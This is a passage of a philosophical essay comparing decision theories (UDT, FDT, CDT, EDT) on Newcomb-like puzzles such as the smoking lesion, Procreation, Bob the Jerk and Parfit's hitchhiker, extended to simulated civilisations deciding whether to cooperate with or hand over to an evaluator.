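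Even the result of a genetic test can correlate with how an agent reasons. Johannes Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) discusses a case of Oesterheld's in which Omega decides whether to fill the box by checking the agent for a gene correlated with two-boxing. Wei Dai noted that Omega might have identified the gene by studying how its carriers choose. If so, followers of UDT could all take one box, and their genes would then be correlated with one-boxing.

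The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the distinction leads to an arbitrary line. He argues that if a physical condition that merely tends to accompany one-boxing were gradually made more sophisticated until it became a full predictor, a tiny change at some point would reverse the advice. The forum writer Heighn quotes this objection in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, a defence of UDT's close relative, functional decision theory (FDT). He answers that the advice depends on whether the process computes the same function as the agent's decision, not on how much it resembles an agent. Sudden reversals also aren't peculiar to FDT, since a small drop in a predictor's accuracy can be enough to make one-boxing no longer the better choice. By Heighn's standard, HonoreDB's trained predictor might count as computing a person's decision, but natural selection would not.

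### The smoking lesion

The *smoking lesion* problem has nearly the same structure as the earlier chewing-gum case. A lesion gives people a desire to smoke and a high risk of cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. As before, CDT allows smoking and EDT seems to forbid it.

According to one of HonoreDB's readers, the Azathoth problem is a version of the smoking lesion problem. Defying one's evolved drives corresponds to smoking, and genes that encourage defiance correspond to the lesion because they make it less likely that a person's ancestors had children. A decision theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but smoking in the lesion problem can therefore recommend defying Azathoth without contradiction.

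Another reader thought the cases differed, because the lesion produces only an urge, which a person can notice and overrule, while people pass on their genes only if they decide to reproduce. But a person's ancestors passed on those genes before the person had anything to decide, so the decision affects only what happens to the genes afterwards. Natural selection has also worked more on urges than on decisions. It favoured sex drive and the pursuit of status long before there was reliable contraception, which now lets people indulge both without having children.

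Azathoth is less of a problem for EDT than the comparison with smoking suggests. A smoker doesn't know whether they have the lesion, so abstaining would be evidence that they don't. But someone deciding whether to have children already knows that they were born, so their decision can't give them any evidence about that.

Treutlein devised a case, *Coin Flip Creation*, in which the agent does have something to learn. Omega tossed a coin when it created the agent. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and made an agent that would take only that box. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and made an agent that would take both boxes. Treutlein thinks the agent should take one box, as EDT recommends, because everyone who does so finds the million.

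A commenter replied with a story about six of Omega's children, three made after heads and three after tails. Teachers of CDT, EDT and theories like UDT each bring up one child of each kind. Every teacher ends up with one rich pupil and one poor one, whatever they taught. Heighn (2022) concludes in *No, EDT did not get it right all along* that the case contains no decision to assess, because the coin toss has already determined the choice. Treutlein had anticipated this objection, pointing out that physics determines all our choices, yet we still have to make them. That is true, but good advice normally changes how people fare, and here it can't. An evaluator that programmed a decision directly into a civilisation would leave it in the same position as Omega's children. Prometheus leaves people more room to decide, because he responds to what they would choose instead of choosing for them.

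### Ancestors who never heard the argument

A follower of UDT can also resist Azathoth by denying that its ancestors made the same decision. Natural selection can favour people who accept an argument only if people have been accepting and rejecting it for many generations, and hardly anyone had considered this argument before 2011. One reader compared acting on it to thinking of a wonderful product and going to the market to buy it, only to find that nobody sells it yet.

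The same reader described a planet where the argument might work. Conditions there stay the same for an enormous number of generations, and every few generations a catastrophe destroys everything except a few spores. Nobody can leave messages, so people keep rediscovering the same reasoning. Someone on that planet who rejected the argument could infer that their ancestors would probably have rejected it too.

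HonoreDB had tried to answer this objection in advance by describing the decision more abstractly. People have always been able to talk themselves out of having children, so our ancestors faced a similar choice even if they had never heard of Newcomb's problem. This restores a little of the argument's force. As another reader acknowledged, someone who decides on very simple grounds may be repeating an ancestor's decision, but human minds are complicated enough to make this rare. The argument could also become stronger if many generations had children because they believed it. Their descendants would then have some reason to take it seriously, even though the first people to accept it were mistaken.

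In Schwarz's case *Procreation*, the ancestor did reason in the same way. Someone who would be miserable with children has reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, this person would probably not exist. They would rather be miserable than never exist, so under FDT they should have children. Schwarz counts this against the theory.

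Heighn supposes that a life without children is worth $1,000,000, a life with them is worth $100,000, and the father's choice matches the child's 99% of the time. Under FDT, having children is worth $99,000 and not having them is worth $10,000, so a follower of FDT has children. A follower of CDT takes the father's choice as given, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and stays childless. Heighn considers the comparison unfair to FDT, because only the follower of FDT has a father who reasoned as they do. If every father shared his child's theory, followers of CDT would almost never be born. One reader objected that anyone making the choice already exists, so Heighn's point matters only to people who care how many branches of the world contain them.

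With these values, FDT recommends having children only if the match exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The 95% in the earlier example would be enough only if parents and children reasoned alike that often. The reader who chose that figure called it a generous estimate even for how often they agree in any way.

### Bob the Jerk

In a 2012 puzzle known as Bob the Jerk, the agent has to create someone else in return for its own existence. Omega gives a person a machine that can create Bob, who would make the person's life worse. In worlds where Bob exists and the person doesn't, Bob has a similar machine and will use it to create the person if and only if the person would create him.

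Suppose that each day of the person's life is worth Y without Bob and Y − X with him, and that the person and Bob are each the original inhabitant of half the worlds. If the person refuses to create Bob, they get Y in half the worlds, for an average of Y/2. If they agree, they get Y − X in every world. Judged in advance, the deal is worth making if X is less than Y/2.

But Bob is probably much rarer than the person, because he has to be someone who analyses this particular person's decisions and acts on the result. If the person starts out in k worlds for every one that starts with Bob, the deal is worthwhile only when

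X < Y / (k + 1)

If k is 1,000, Bob can't make life more than about 0.1% worse. We can also imagine an Anti-Bob, who creates people only if they refuse to create Bob. Unless there is some reason to think Bob is more likely than Anti-Bob, their offers cancel out.

Conditional cooperators make a similar bargain on much better terms when they release candidates that would have released them. If evaluators and candidates come from the same distribution, and there is about one insider for each outsider, k is close to 1. Each evaluator can also examine its candidates instead of having to imagine them.

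### What a simulated civilisation can still affect

Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 simulated planets and shuts down 900 of them after seeing how their early societies behaved. A civilisation on one of the remaining planets may have survived because its ancestors cooperated. If it follows CDT, this gives it no reason to cooperate, because its actions can't affect the evaluator's past decisions to create and keep it. But they can affect whether the evaluator later releases it or shuts it down, so the earlier inequality for release still applies to civilisations that follow CDT.

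After its release, the civilisation is in the position of *Parfit's hitchhiker*. A driver who is good at judging whether people will keep their word finds a traveller stranded in the desert. He will take the traveller to town only if he expects to be paid on arrival. Once in town, a follower of UDT pays, but a follower of CDT or EDT sees no reason to, so the driver would have left such a traveller behind.

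The hitchhiker and the civilisation both exist before they get what they want, so they can bind themselves while there is still something to gain. Armstrong's objection that the deal comes too late therefore doesn't apply to them. Even a civilisation that followed CDT would want to commit itself to future handovers if it thought its evaluator could tell whether it had done so. It can do this only if it knows release is possible, so an evaluator that keeps the possibility secret can't get cooperation this way.

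A civilisation at the end of a long chain of handovers also has more reason than we do to take its origins seriously. It can't say that none of its predecessors considered the argument, since each had to decide whether to hand over. Let r be the chance that its immediate predecessor decided as it does. In the earlier example, a world was worth 0.9 to a civilisation that kept it and 0.85 to one that handed it over. Before knowing whether it would receive a world, the civilisation could expect 0.85r from a policy of handing over and 0.9(1 − r) from one of refusing. Handing over is better if r exceeds about 51.4%.

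This is far below the 91% in Procreation, because a civilisation loses much less by handing over than a parent loses by living a miserable life. So if a civilisation follows UDT and assigns zero value to never receiving a world, it would hand over if its predecessor's reasoning were even slightly informative about its own. But handovers can also become common because civilisations inherit a habit of making them. If that is the only reason the civilisation's choice matches its predecessor's, UDT gives it no more reason to keep the habit than it gives us to obey Azathoth.

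An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by selecting civilisations based on what they want. Schwarz would design agents this way, to follow CDT and care about others, much like the partly Kantian agents described earlier. Heighn objects that this doesn't repair CDT, just as declaring the opening position a win wouldn't improve a chess program. That may be a fair criticism of CDT, but an evaluator is looking for a good successor rather than a good decision theory. A civilisation that cares about its candidates has a reason to hand over to them regardless of what it believes about its own origins.

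### Agents selected for doing wrong

Katsaris also asked about parents who had a child only because they were 99.9% certain it would become a jihadi. By Prometheus's logic, the child would have to go on jihad even after rejecting the religion, and even if the parents had since become atheists. HonoreDB agreed that this was a better example than Azathoth. Parents do try to predict their children, however badly, so it isn't enough to reply that the selector merely copied what worked before.

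Followers of CDT and EDT can refuse, since they already exist. For a follower of UDT, let v be the value of existing and w the cost of the wrong by the agent's own moral values, and suppose again that never existing is worth nothing. If the selector is right 95% of the time, obeying is the better policy when

0.95(v − w) > 0.05v

or when w is less than about 95% of v. A very reliable selector could therefore get such an agent to do serious wrong. But w includes the harm to everyone else, so an agent that values a victim's life as much as its own would still refuse to kill. The limit also falls quickly as prediction gets worse. If the selector is right only 60% of the time, obeying is better only when w is less than a third of v. And if the selector would otherwise have created someone just as happy who did no harm, an impartial agent has no reason to obey at all.

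Another reader thought that people should refuse as a group. If every possible child would disobey, parents would gain nothing by having children for such a purpose. An individual who badly wants to have existed would still be tempted to obey, because a selector can create the people it expects to obey.

A hostile simulator might create only civilisations that it expects to betray their makers. A civilisation that learned this could take one box in Newcomb's problem and still refuse to betray anyone, as long as it cared more about avoiding the harm than about having existed. If the simulator also offered to release the civilisation in return for a betrayal, that would be an ordinary bribe, which could tempt even a follower of causal decision theory.
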